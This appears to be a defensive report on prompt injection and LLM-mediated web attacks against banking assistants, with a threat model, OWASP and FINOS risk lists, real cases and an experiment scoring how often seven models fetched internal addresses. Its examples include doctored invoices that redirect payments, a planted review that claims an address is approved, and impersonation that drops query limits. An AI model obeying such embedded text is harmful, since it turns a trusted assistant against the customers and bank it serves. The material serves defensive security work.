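# Securing language models inside banking and enterprise systems, and what web application firewalls miss

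## How language models are connected to bank and enterprise systems

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, writes text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding it until the answer is complete. Banks and other large firms have connected these models to their customer chat, their internal documents and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that their own software uses to read accounts and move money. Securing such a system means stopping people from using the model to reach data or money they have no right to. This differs from older web security mainly because an attack on a language model can be an ordinary, grammatical sentence.

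A language model by itself has no record of a customer's balance and cannot transfer money. The software around it provides the account data and the means to transfer money, which is why *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for the model together with its prompts, document search, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators.

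The system prompt is text that the operator (here, the bank) writes in advance and the application puts before every conversation. It gives the assistant's purpose and the subjects it should decline. Customers do not normally see it, but Natanzi and Tang advise operators to assume that someone may extract it and to keep secrets out of it.

Retrieval means fetching documents or records and placing them in the model's input before it answers. A model whose training ended last year can quote this month's overdraft fee because the application first searches the bank's fee schedule and adds the relevant paragraph to the input.

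A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a request to read the balance of account A. It contains the name of a function and the values to give it. The model only writes the request. Ordinary code then runs or refuses it, and adds the result to the model's next input. Engineers call a model an agent when it chooses and makes a series of tool calls to finish a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a model joined to external tools, external data, memory and a planning workflow, which pursues loosely specified goals without a person stepping in at each stage.

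### Answering and acting

Banks use the word "agent" more loosely than that. Macquarie Bank in Australia applies it to Q, a chatbot that at launch answered common questions about payment limits and processing times and passed anything it couldn't handle to staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Macquarie Bank rolls out AI agent to personalise customer support*. Someone who tricks a chatbot like this gets a wrong or embarrassing answer. Since July 2026, the corporate assistant at DBS in Singapore has also retrieved and analysed account and transaction data inside the conversation, for 350,000 clients, as The Business Times reported in *DBS rolls out agentic AI to 350,000 corporate clients* (2026). The British bank Starling has an opt-in assistant, running on Gemini, that can also take actions. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) lists automatic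 transfers into savings pots and organising bill payments among its tasks.

For security, it is useful to separate tool calls that can change something outside the conversation from those that only read data. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Read-only access also carries risk. An assistant that cannot make payments can still show one customer another customer's transactions if the retrieval step fetches records the user has no right to see, and improving the model's behavior does not fix that step.

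### Where banks use these systems in late 2026

The Hindustan Times reports that all the major US banks use agents in wealth management, payments, transactions and other corporate functions, and that several have recently tightened their controls on them. The claim is sweeping and leaves out how much the agents are allowed to do on their own.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the survey behind the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It drew 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered it in full. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. These figures come from The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which cautions that they describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Firms were willing to use agents for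 internal productivity, coding and customer communications. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The numbers are lower worldwide. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were in the back office, led by process automation at 79%. The other was customer support, at 74%. BNY, the American custody bank, was an early back-office case. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, by June 2025 it had one agent that validated payment instructions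 and another that found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to patch them and asked a manager for approval.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. The local news site HK01 reported in *代理型AI席捲金融業* that 30% used agents, another 25% were piloting them, and 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems.

The 80%, 52% and 30% figures are not directly comparable, since the samples differ and firms probably define "agent" differently. The contrast between the 90% in Hong Kong that have made the connection and the few in Britain that let an agent act freely is more informative. Even so, using agents for payments is already hard to reconcile with advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

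### A running example, hop by hop

A fictional retail bank has an assistant in its mobile app. The assistant has tools to read balances and transactions, search the bank's policy documents, read documents that customers send in, and propose payments, but it cannot send payments itself. *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar real system, in which the assistant prepares a payment and the customer authorises it with a tap. The article also reports that small businesses will soon be able to upload an image of a bill for the assistant to pay.

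Suppose a customer of the fictional bank photographs a plumber's invoice, uploads it and types, "Pay this from my current account if there's enough left after rent." The request then travels as follows.

1. App to gateway. The app sends the message and the image over the internet to the bank's API gateway, which checks that the customer has logged in. The web application firewall, a filter that compares web traffic with attack rules, stands here too.
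2. Gateway to assistant application. The gateway hands the request to the assistant application, the ordinary code that runs the conversation. This code puts the image in the document store.
3. Application to model. The application assembles a single input from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. It sends this to the model, which an outside vendor hosts.
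4. Model to application. The model returns either prose for the customer or a tool call. In this case the first thing back is a call to read the uploaded document.
5. Application to internal services. The application runs the call against the service concerned: the accounts API, the policy search, the document store or the payments API.
6. Internal services to application. The result comes back, for instance the text of the invoice. The application adds it to the input and returns to hop 3.
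7. Application to customer. Once the model returns prose instead of another tool call, the application sends the answer back through the gateway to the app. Any proposed payment appears as a confirmation screen with payee, account number and amount.
8. Approval to payments. The customer taps to approve, and the app sends the approval through the gateway to the payments API. The model has no part in this hop.

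Hops 3 to 6 form a loop. For the plumber's invoice, the loop runs four times: once to read the document, once to fetch the balance and recent transactions, once to look up the limit on payments to new payees, and once to submit the proposal. A fifth pass through hops 3 and 4 produces the closing message. One external request therefore leads to four calls to internal systems, none of which the customer specified exactly.

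Real deployments split or merge these steps, but the outline is fairly common. The software firm Backbase sells banks a product that it says lets them decide which data and tools an agent may use and where a person must approve. Backbase also says that customers must explicitly confirm consequential requests. The product already runs at more than ten banks, according to The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking*.

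As first built, the application signs in to the internal services at hop 5 with its own service account, which can read any customer's bank account. The tool call contains the number of the bank account to read. By the last pass through hop 3, the input contains text from the bank, the customer, the plumber and anyone who has recently sent the customer money, because each incoming transfer includes a reference that the sender typed.

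### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its operator's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. For instance, a customer of the example bank might send a chat message at hop 1 that tries to get the assistant to read someone else's account.

In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model later reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the standard British example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. At the example bank, a fraudster could send the customer a doctored invoice with a line telling the model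 to propose payment to a different account. The invoice image passes the gateway at hop 1 as a harmless picture, and its words reach the application as text only at hop 6.

Banking security puts great weight on establishing who is logged in, but this does not prevent indirect injection. The fraudster needs no account at the bank and never uses its website. The logged-in user is the victim, who has passed every identity check and made a reasonable request.

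Jailbreaking, as Natanzi and Tang use the term, means inducing a model to break its safety policies, for example to write something abusive. A prompt injection may aim to do this, but an injected instruction to change a payee looks like ordinary business and breaks no rule about what a model may write.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

People who come to prompt injection from web security tend to group it with SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old and very well understood. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. Suppose the bank's website lets customers search transactions by merchant, and its code pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a merchant's name, and the database will run it as part of the command. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*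 lists data theft and destruction among the results.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the database command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately as the value for that placeholder. The database engine then treats the text as data and never as a command, whatever it contains.

David C argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data. At hop 3 the system prompt, the customer's message and the invoice become one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can label the untrusted part as data, vendors can train models to give real instructions priority, and filters can look for injection attempts. In his view, all of these add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They do lower the odds of a successful attack. But attackers can usually try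 again, and a trained preference leaves some chance of success each time, whereas a parameterised query is as reliable on the thousandth attempt as on the first.

David C's argument concerns current models, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He reasons from how the models work and does not measure how often attacks on any particular model succeed, so a bank cannot use his post to estimate its own assistant's failure rate. Parameterised queries still belong at hop 5, where they prevent the SQL injection that can occur if the model writes SQL or supplies values that the application pastes into SQL.

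David C proposes replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that someone who lacks that authority tricks into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The example bank's system is the same kind of deputy, because its service account can read any customer's records and the model fills in the account number.

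Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so he advises designers to assume it will sometimes be tricked and to limit the consequences. In its interim advice on agents of August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC likewise tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework.

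David C also suggests judging the impact of prompt injection on a model that can call tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the assistant as first built, someone outside the bank could read any customer's transactions and draft payments for customers to approve. He writes that if the risk remaining after mitigation is too great for the system's security, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

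## Deciding which risks matter for a given deployment

David C's test gives one worst case for the whole assistant, based on what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. A security team with limited time also needs to know what to fix first. It can work that out with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, by what route and with what result.

### Building the threat model

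The team begins by listing every source of text the model reads and who writes it, since anyone whose words reach the model has some chance of steering it. At the example bank, developers write the system prompt and tool descriptions, staff write the policy documents, and customers write the chat messages. Outsiders write the references on incoming transfers and most of the invoices that customers upload. The references are easy to overlook because they reach the model inside account records from the bank's own systems.

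The team also lists every secret or record that can enter the model's input. The list includes the logged-in customer's accounts and, through the service account, every other customer's. It also includes uploaded documents, policy pages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. The team leaves out the service account's password, because the application uses it to sign in and never puts it in the model's input.

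The actions the model can cause come next. They include opening an account record, searching policies, reading a document, drafting a payment and answering the customer, who may act on a false answer. The model can also run up a bill if the bank pays its vendor by the amount of text processed.

The team can now match texts with actions and give each combination two scores. The control score is 1 if only bank staff can write the text, 2 if a logged-in customer can, and 3 if an outsider can. The harm score is 1 for a nuisance, 2 for a serious loss to one customer or a contained loss to the bank, and 3 for harm to many customers. The team then ranks the combinations by the product of the two scores.

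| Text the model reads | Who controls it | What it could cause | Control | Cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded invoice or payment reference | An outsider | The assistant reads other customers' accounts | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Uploaded invoice or payment reference | An outsider | The assistant drafts a payment to a fraudster and the customer approves it | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Chat message | A logged-in customer | The assistant shows that customer other people's transactions | 2 | 3 | 6 |
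| Chat message | A logged-in customer | A long chain of model and tool calls runs up the bank's bill | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy documents | Bank staff | The assistant gives many customers the wrong fee | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chat message | A logged-in customer | The assistant reveals its system prompt and tool descriptions | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the scores only ranks the rows. A risk with a product of 6 is not twice as dangerous as one with a product of 3, and another team could reasonably score some rows differently. The top row is the most debatable because, if a doctored invoice gets the assistant to open a stranger's account, the records appear in the victim's own chat and the fraudster still needs a way to get them out. The team still scores the harm at 3 because David C's test requires assuming the worst.

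The bank can also use the scores to see where a change would help most. It has little influence over who writes invoices, so it can hardly lower the control scores, but it can lower the cost scores. If the application let the account tool open only the logged-in customer's accounts, the score in the top row would fall from 9 to 6, and the score for a customer reading other people's transactions would fall from 6 to 2.

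Each row still covers several steps, and the bank can block an attack at any of them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) splits attacks on a healthcare assistant into preconditions (what must already have gone wrong), execution (the active attack) and final impact. It draws each attacker's goal as a tree in which the attacker must complete any one branch (OR), all branches (AND), or all branches in a fixed order.

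In the payment row, the precondition is that the customer either uploads a doctored invoice or receives a transfer with a planted reference. In the execution step, the model drafts a payment to the fraudster and the customer then approves it. The impact is the lost money. Scanning uploaded files covers only the invoice, while checking the payee at the approval screen covers both routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly report that many separate threats to their healthcare assistant converged on a few dominant paths with shared choke points.

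Nagaraja and Bahsi score the steps of an attack with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rate software flaws by factors such as how complex an attack is and what privileges it needs. Scores for conventional flaws can come from public records, but many attacks through conversation have no such records, so they supply explicit assumptions for those steps. Their method helps a team compare defences within one design, but its scores do not predict how often an attack will succeed.

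### The OWASP list for 2026

A team working alone will miss some risks, so it helps to check the finished table against a public list. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The latest edition came out on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). The right-hand column below applies each risk to the example bank.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | How it could appear at the example bank |
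|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A doctored invoice changes the payee |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | One customer sees another's transactions |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can open every customer's account |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A vendor supplies a tampered model or component |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training data skews the answers |
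| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One conversation sets off hundreds of model calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant misreads a balance and drafts a payment the customer can't afford |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone plants text in the index behind the policy search |
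| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The application pastes the model's words into a database command |

The embeddings in the ninth entry are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and document search often relies on them. An SC Media article produced with OWASP adds that when several customers share an index of embeddings, one may be able to infer things about another's documents even though the login controls work.

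Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists its root causes as too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The example bank limits autonomy by requiring a customer to approve every payment, but it gives the assistant too many permissions. Larry Maccherone of the software firm Lumenize objects to the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains code, but it is a poor reason to leave the account tool's permissions unchanged, because the assistant can do everything the bank built it for without access to other customers' accounts.

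Improper output handling fell the furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened the entry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now includes apps that automatically fetch web content mentioned in a model's answer, which an attacker can use to extract data. Invicti, which quotes the OWASP document at length, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The example bank still has good reason not to postpone checking what its application does with the model's output, because that handling could give an attacker the missing way to extract the records in the threat model's top row.

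OWASP publishes a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first released in December 2025, for models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The example assistant calls tools in a loop, so its team should check both lists.

### What reported incidents can show

Hundreds of practitioners had always decided the ranking by judgment. For 2026, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' votes determined three quarters of the ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders gave the incident data less weight so that a single noisy year could not override the practitioners.

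The two sources disagreed most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP says this is because firms fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. Both explanations are plausible, but the count cannot confirm either, since it would be just as low if attacks succeeded and the victims never noticed or reported them. Public vulnerability databases mostly cover products that many firms use, so a bank that finds a hole in its own assistant has little reason to file an entry.

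Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Reported incidents are good evidence that a risk people had discounted keeps occurring in real use. The example bank's table misses this risk because it starts from texts that someone could tamper with, and a model can misstate a fee even when every document is correct. The team should add a row for errors that involve no attacker.

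Incident counts alone are not enough to estimate how likely a given failure is at a given bank, because that also requires knowing how many systems were exposed and, for attacks, how many attempts people made. Any model in use can make a mistake, but an injection also needs an attacker, so misinformation could have the highest count even if injection is the greater danger to a system that drafts payments. Counts also don't reflect severity, since a wrong opening time and an emptied account are one incident each. For a particular deployment, the incident list is more useful for finding risks the assessment has missed than for ranking those already in it.

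### The agent risks in the FINOS framework

OWASP writes for every industry, whereas members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) wrote the *AI Governance Framework* (version 3, dated 26 October 2026) for financial services. It catalogues risks and countermeasures and groups the risks as operational, security or regulatory. FINOS also suggests a procedure for working out which risks apply to a particular use. The examples come from banking. In the one for inaccurate outputs, a customer asks a chatbot for their last five transactions, and it invents one at a merchant that does not exist.

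FINOS divides the risks of agents more finely than OWASP, which has one entry for excessive agency. FINOS names these risks in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

Authorization bypass occurs when a system performs an action that the person behind the request has no right to perform. The example assistant, as first built, is vulnerable to this because it is a confused deputy.

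Tool-chain manipulation is harder to spot because each call may be legitimate on its own. The assistant is supposed to read documents and propose payments. The harm comes from a false account number that enters with the document and is passed from one call to the next until it reaches the payment.

The catalogue's entry on compromised tool servers concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and describes them to the model. An attacker who takes over the server can change both the results it returns and the descriptions, which the model reads as part of its input. The example bank runs all its own tools, but if it bought a company-lookup service from a supplier, it would have to add that supplier to the threat model as another author of the model's input.

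Poisoned memory is a risk when an agent saves notes for later use. The example assistant keeps only the current conversation, so a planted instruction disappears when the conversation ends. If the bank later let it remember regular payees, one doctored invoice could put a false account number in its memory, and the assistant might use that number for months.

FINOS also lists credential theft and misplaced trust between agents. The example bank can rank these risks lower because it keeps passwords out of the model's input and runs only one agent.

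A bank's team needs to review its table again whenever it adds a tool, a source of text or a form of memory, and whenever it learns that the model has changed. FINOS notes in its submission that deployed systems often drift from the design the firm approved, and warns in its framework that vendors can change a model without telling customers.

### Whether leakage and injection are separate risks

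People who work in finance seem to worry about prompt injection much less than the OWASP vote suggests. For the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), respondents named the three greatest security risks of using AI. Leakage of sensitive data came first at 61%, followed by excessive permissions for agents at 33% and theft of data through retrieval tools at 27%. Only 19% chose prompt injection or jailbreaks.

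The Alliance, a non-profit industry body, collected 340 survey responses between 15 January and 1 March 2026. It recruited people through its members, partner organisations and events. 37% of respondents worked for banks or credit unions and 19% for fintech firms. The others included insurers, investment managers, cloud providers and regulators. The Alliance says the results show general direction and do not measure the whole industry precisely. The survey's sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for controlling AI agents and protecting the data they use.

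In the same survey, 20% of respondents reported AI-related security incidents and another 21% were unsure whether any had occurred. Nearly a third skipped the question. If the percentages exclude those who skipped it, the 20% is fewer than 50 people, some of whom may work for the same firm. People whose employers restrict what they may disclose were probably more likely to skip the question, so the true share could be higher. The 21% is more worrying for a bank, because a firm that cannot tell whether it has had an incident cannot use its own history to rate its risks.

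Leakage and injection overlap, because leakage is a result and injection is one way of causing it, so the gap between 61% and 19% doesn't necessarily mean that injection matters less. When a doctored invoice leads the example assistant to open a stranger's account, the event is both. A respondent who fears that attack could have ticked leakage, retrieval tools, excessive permissions or injection, but had only three choices. The classifiers that sorted OWASP's incidents may have had the same difficulty, since the public record of a leak often describes what got out but not how. This could partly explain why prompt injection scored so low on incidents.

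Some leaks happen without an attacker. One security chief told the Alliance about staff who had put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them, unaware of the firm's policy. Training, or a block on sending such data outside, might have prevented this, but defences against injection would not have. Injection can also do harm without leaking data, for example by changing a payee.

Which control to buy therefore depends on whether the harm requires someone else's text. Limiting which records the assistant can open helps in both cases, while a filter that looks for malicious instructions does nothing about an honest employee's mistake. Because the bank's table has separate columns for the text and its effect, the team can record a leak caused by injection without choosing between the two labels.

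### Cost exhaustion and data poisoning

An attacker can also hurt a bank by running up the cost of its model. OWASP moved this risk, unbounded consumption, from tenth to sixth, and Invicti explains that the emphasis has shifted from knocking a service offline to requests that cost the attacker almost nothing but can be expensive to answer. FINOS calls this "denial of wallet" and notes that it can happen by accident, for example when a script or agent with poor limits makes far more calls than planned.

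Costs in the example system grow faster than the number of passes through its loop, because the application sends the whole input again on every pass. Suppose the input starts at 4,000 tokens and each tool result adds 500. The plumber's invoice took five passes, which comes to 25,000 input tokens in total. A request that ran for 100 passes would use 2,875,000, which is 115 times as many tokens for 20 times as many passes, although vendors may charge less for repeated input. A limit on the number of messages a customer can send would not prevent this, since the customer sent only one. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, speaking to ReversingLabs, recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on agent steps and tool calls, timeouts, and automatic cut-offs for abnormal use.

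Data poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from. The example bank rents its model from a vendor and cannot practically inspect the training data, so it depends on the vendor to guard against poisoning. The bank controls the documents behind its policy search. False text in those documents can mislead every customer whose question brings it up, but it doesn't change the model, and staff can delete it once they find it. Removing something a model has learned is much harder. If the bank later decided to train its own model on past customer chats, the training data would include text written by customers, and the control score for that data would rise from 1 to 2.

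## How a message becomes an attack on a core system

Each row of the bank's threat model links a text, such as an invoice, to a harm, such as access to a stranger's account records. The text does damage only when the application passes the model's output to a component that acts on it, such as a database, an internal API or the customer's browser. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) call this an LLM-mediated web attack, in which the model turns text that an attacker controls into input that exploits a conventional flaw.

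They argue that the model usually creates no new low-level flaw but gives an attacker a way to reach one that already exists in the component receiving its output. The example bank's developers wrote its accounts API for other bank software, which only requested the right customer's records, so they saw no need to check who owned an account. Once a model fills in the account number, anyone who can influence the model can influence the number. Similarly, the web security survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as intermediaries that spread and amplify older web vulnerabilities.

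Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight forms of the attack, each named after an older flaw. They took five from published work and constructed the other three by analogy, testing one of those three. The published examples are flaws that researchers found or demonstrated, not thefts by criminals. In one, a chat page from the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran code from the model's answer in the user's browser.

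### A plain request that becomes a database query

The example assistant's account tool accepts an account number, and the bank's own code handles everything else. Suppose the bank adds a tool that runs any database query the model writes, so that the assistant can answer open questions such as "How much did I spend on trains last winter?" A question then goes through these steps.

1. The customer types the question in ordinary English.
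2. The application gives the model the question and the names of the database's tables and columns.
3. The model writes an SQL query.
4. The application runs the query under its own database login.
5. The application gives the result to the model, which writes the answer.

The customer's words determine which query runs, even though the customer never accesses the database directly. If the database login can read every table, a request for all customers' addresses can become a valid query that returns them. The web application firewall inspects only English at hop 1, because the SQL first appears inside the bank.

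For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a test job site with this design. It used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a software library that connects models to databases, and its database login could read and change everything. With LangChain's standard prompt, requests in plain English were enough to copy the table of users or change someone's phone number. Each of these attacks succeeded in all 30 runs.

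A rule added to the prompt then gave the model the logged-in user's ID and required it to return only that user's records. A request for another user's email address now failed, because the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users, and no such record exists. But when the person making the request claimed to be the other user, the model dropped the condition that limited the query to the logged-in user. That attack also worked in all 30 runs.

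Parameterised queries do not solve this problem, because the model writes the whole query, not just the value for a placeholder. The database can still reject the query if the application's login lacks permission to run it.

The models in this experiment are now old. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models, simple commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. That is progress against injection, but a database tool can leak data even without an injection attack.

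Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes such a leak at one of the company's clients. A tester found a chatbot, still in development, that the client had left open to the internet. He tried prompt injection for an hour without success, but the chatbot told him that it passed queries to a set of database agents and listed the tables they could read. When he asked for the contents of a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first 100 rows, which contained real, highly sensitive customer data. The site was offline before the end of the working day.

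The system was live and held real records, although Black Lantern Security reports no misuse by anyone else. The site logged every visitor in as an administrator, so a proper login would have kept this tester out. But at a bank, any customer could log in and make the same request.

### A request for another customer's record

A system can have the same weakness even when the model writes no SQL. A customer of the example bank might type, "Show me last month's transactions on my joint account," and give the number of an account that belongs to someone else. The model copies the number into a tool call, and the application sends the call to the accounts API using the application's own service account. The API confirms that the service account may read customer records, but it does not check whether the customer owns the requested account. It returns the transactions, and the model shows them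 to the customer.

Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. In the older version, an attacker changes an account number in a web address and sees someone else's page. The flaw doesn't depend on the model, but the model makes the attack easier because the attacker doesn't need to know how to format a request to the internal API.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell a case that the researcher Sumit Shah published in November 2025. A company's public chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. Order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could guess them. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details, and would handle several orders in one message. The evidence for this case is Shah's own account.

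Other researchers have found similar flaws in chatbot systems without going through the model, so a test that only tries to trick the model could miss them. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how two researchers could access any applicant's contact details and chats through the internal API of the recruitment chatbot used by most McDonald's franchisees. Praetorian's *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter* traces a critical vulnerability in another chat application to one misconfigured setting in the connection between the application and its AI service.

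A filter that looks for malicious instructions would find little in the joint-account request, which is polite, grammatical and on topic. An honest customer who mistyped one digit could get the same result. The accounts API has to compare the account's owner with the logged-in customer, because the wording of the message may not reveal the problem.

### An address that outsiders cannot reach

Banks and other firms run internal services that accept connections only from inside their own network. Some require no password because their developers assumed no outsider could connect. In a server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server inside the network to connect for them.

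Suppose the example bank adds a tool that opens web pages, so that the assistant can check a supplier's details against an invoice. The tool runs on the bank's server. An attacker sends a message that leads the model to give the tool the address of an internal administration page instead of the supplier's website. The tool opens the page and returns the contents to the model, which includes them in its answer, so the attacker can read them without connecting to the internal service.

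Researchers have reached internal systems through commercial AI products in this way. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* reports that its team exploited the ability of Microsoft's Copilot Studio to make web requests to gain access to internal databases and the service from which Microsoft's cloud servers read their configuration. SecurityWeek reports that the security engineer Jacob Krut found a related flaw in ChatGPT, which let someone building a custom version enter an internal address in its settings. This attack did not require a chat message to manipulate the model, so it demonstrates the network flaw but not the model's part in exploiting it.

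### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable concert-listings site with a chat assistant, to see how readily different models would fetch internal addresses. The assistant had one tool, which fetched whatever web address the model gave it. The same server also ran an administration service that held user records, could delete users and events, and accepted connections only from the server itself. The attacker had no login but could chat with the assistant, post text such as a concert review, and guess the addresses of common administration pages.

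In four direct scenarios, the attacker typed the request into the chat. In the first, the attacker aimed to find out whether a service was running on the server, in the second to read user records, and in the third to make a change such as deleting a user. In the fourth, the attacker also made a change, but through an address that returned an empty reply, so the researchers had to confirm it from a log. In the indirect scenario, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review. An ordinary user later asked what people thought of the concert, and the model read the review to answer.

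The experiment tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials for each scenario. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of ten. For the direct attacks in the table, the models had the ordinary system prompt.

| Model | Find a service | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
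| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same each time, so the large differences come from the models. A model that resisted one attack could still fail another. GPT-oss never gave the attacker user records, but it made the requested change in all ten trials. Gemini 3 Pro would not look for services but also made the change every time. A bank that tests only whether its assistant leaks data would therefore learn little about whether an attacker can get it to alter data.

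The hardened prompt listed the addresses the model could fetch and told it to refuse all others. It blocked the four direct attacks on every model but did not reliably block the planted review, which now claimed that the internal address had been added to the approved list. Successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. The approved list and the review were both text in the model's input, so the model could follow either one. Ordinary code that compared the requested address with a stored list would not have read the review.

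Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that hardening the prompt made the attack on Llama more effective. Their numbers only weakly support this, because they also added text to the review to get around the hardened prompt, and either change could explain the increase. The clearer result is that the hardened prompt failed in all ten trials against a review written to defeat it.

Each scenario's score comes from ten trials in one conversation, so ten successes are weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations. After the first trial, the model's input included its own earlier answers, which could make it more likely to repeat itself. Claude Opus 4.6 began with long explanations of why it was refusing and ended with nearly one-word refusals.

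The zeros are also limited evidence that a model is safe. Even if the trials had been independent, a model that failed one time in four would have about a 6% chance of resisting all ten attacks (0.75¹⁰). The researchers also did not refine their messages to overcome the models that refused. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted these particular attacks, which is a good reason to prefer them to Llama 3.3 for this job, but not a good reason to give them a tool that can open any address.

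### Instructions in emails, documents and records

TicketOracle's planted review is an indirect injection, and attackers have begun to leave such text in public places. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures cover the open web and are weak evidence about a bank's inbox, where a fraudster can choose the recipient.

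#### EchoLeak

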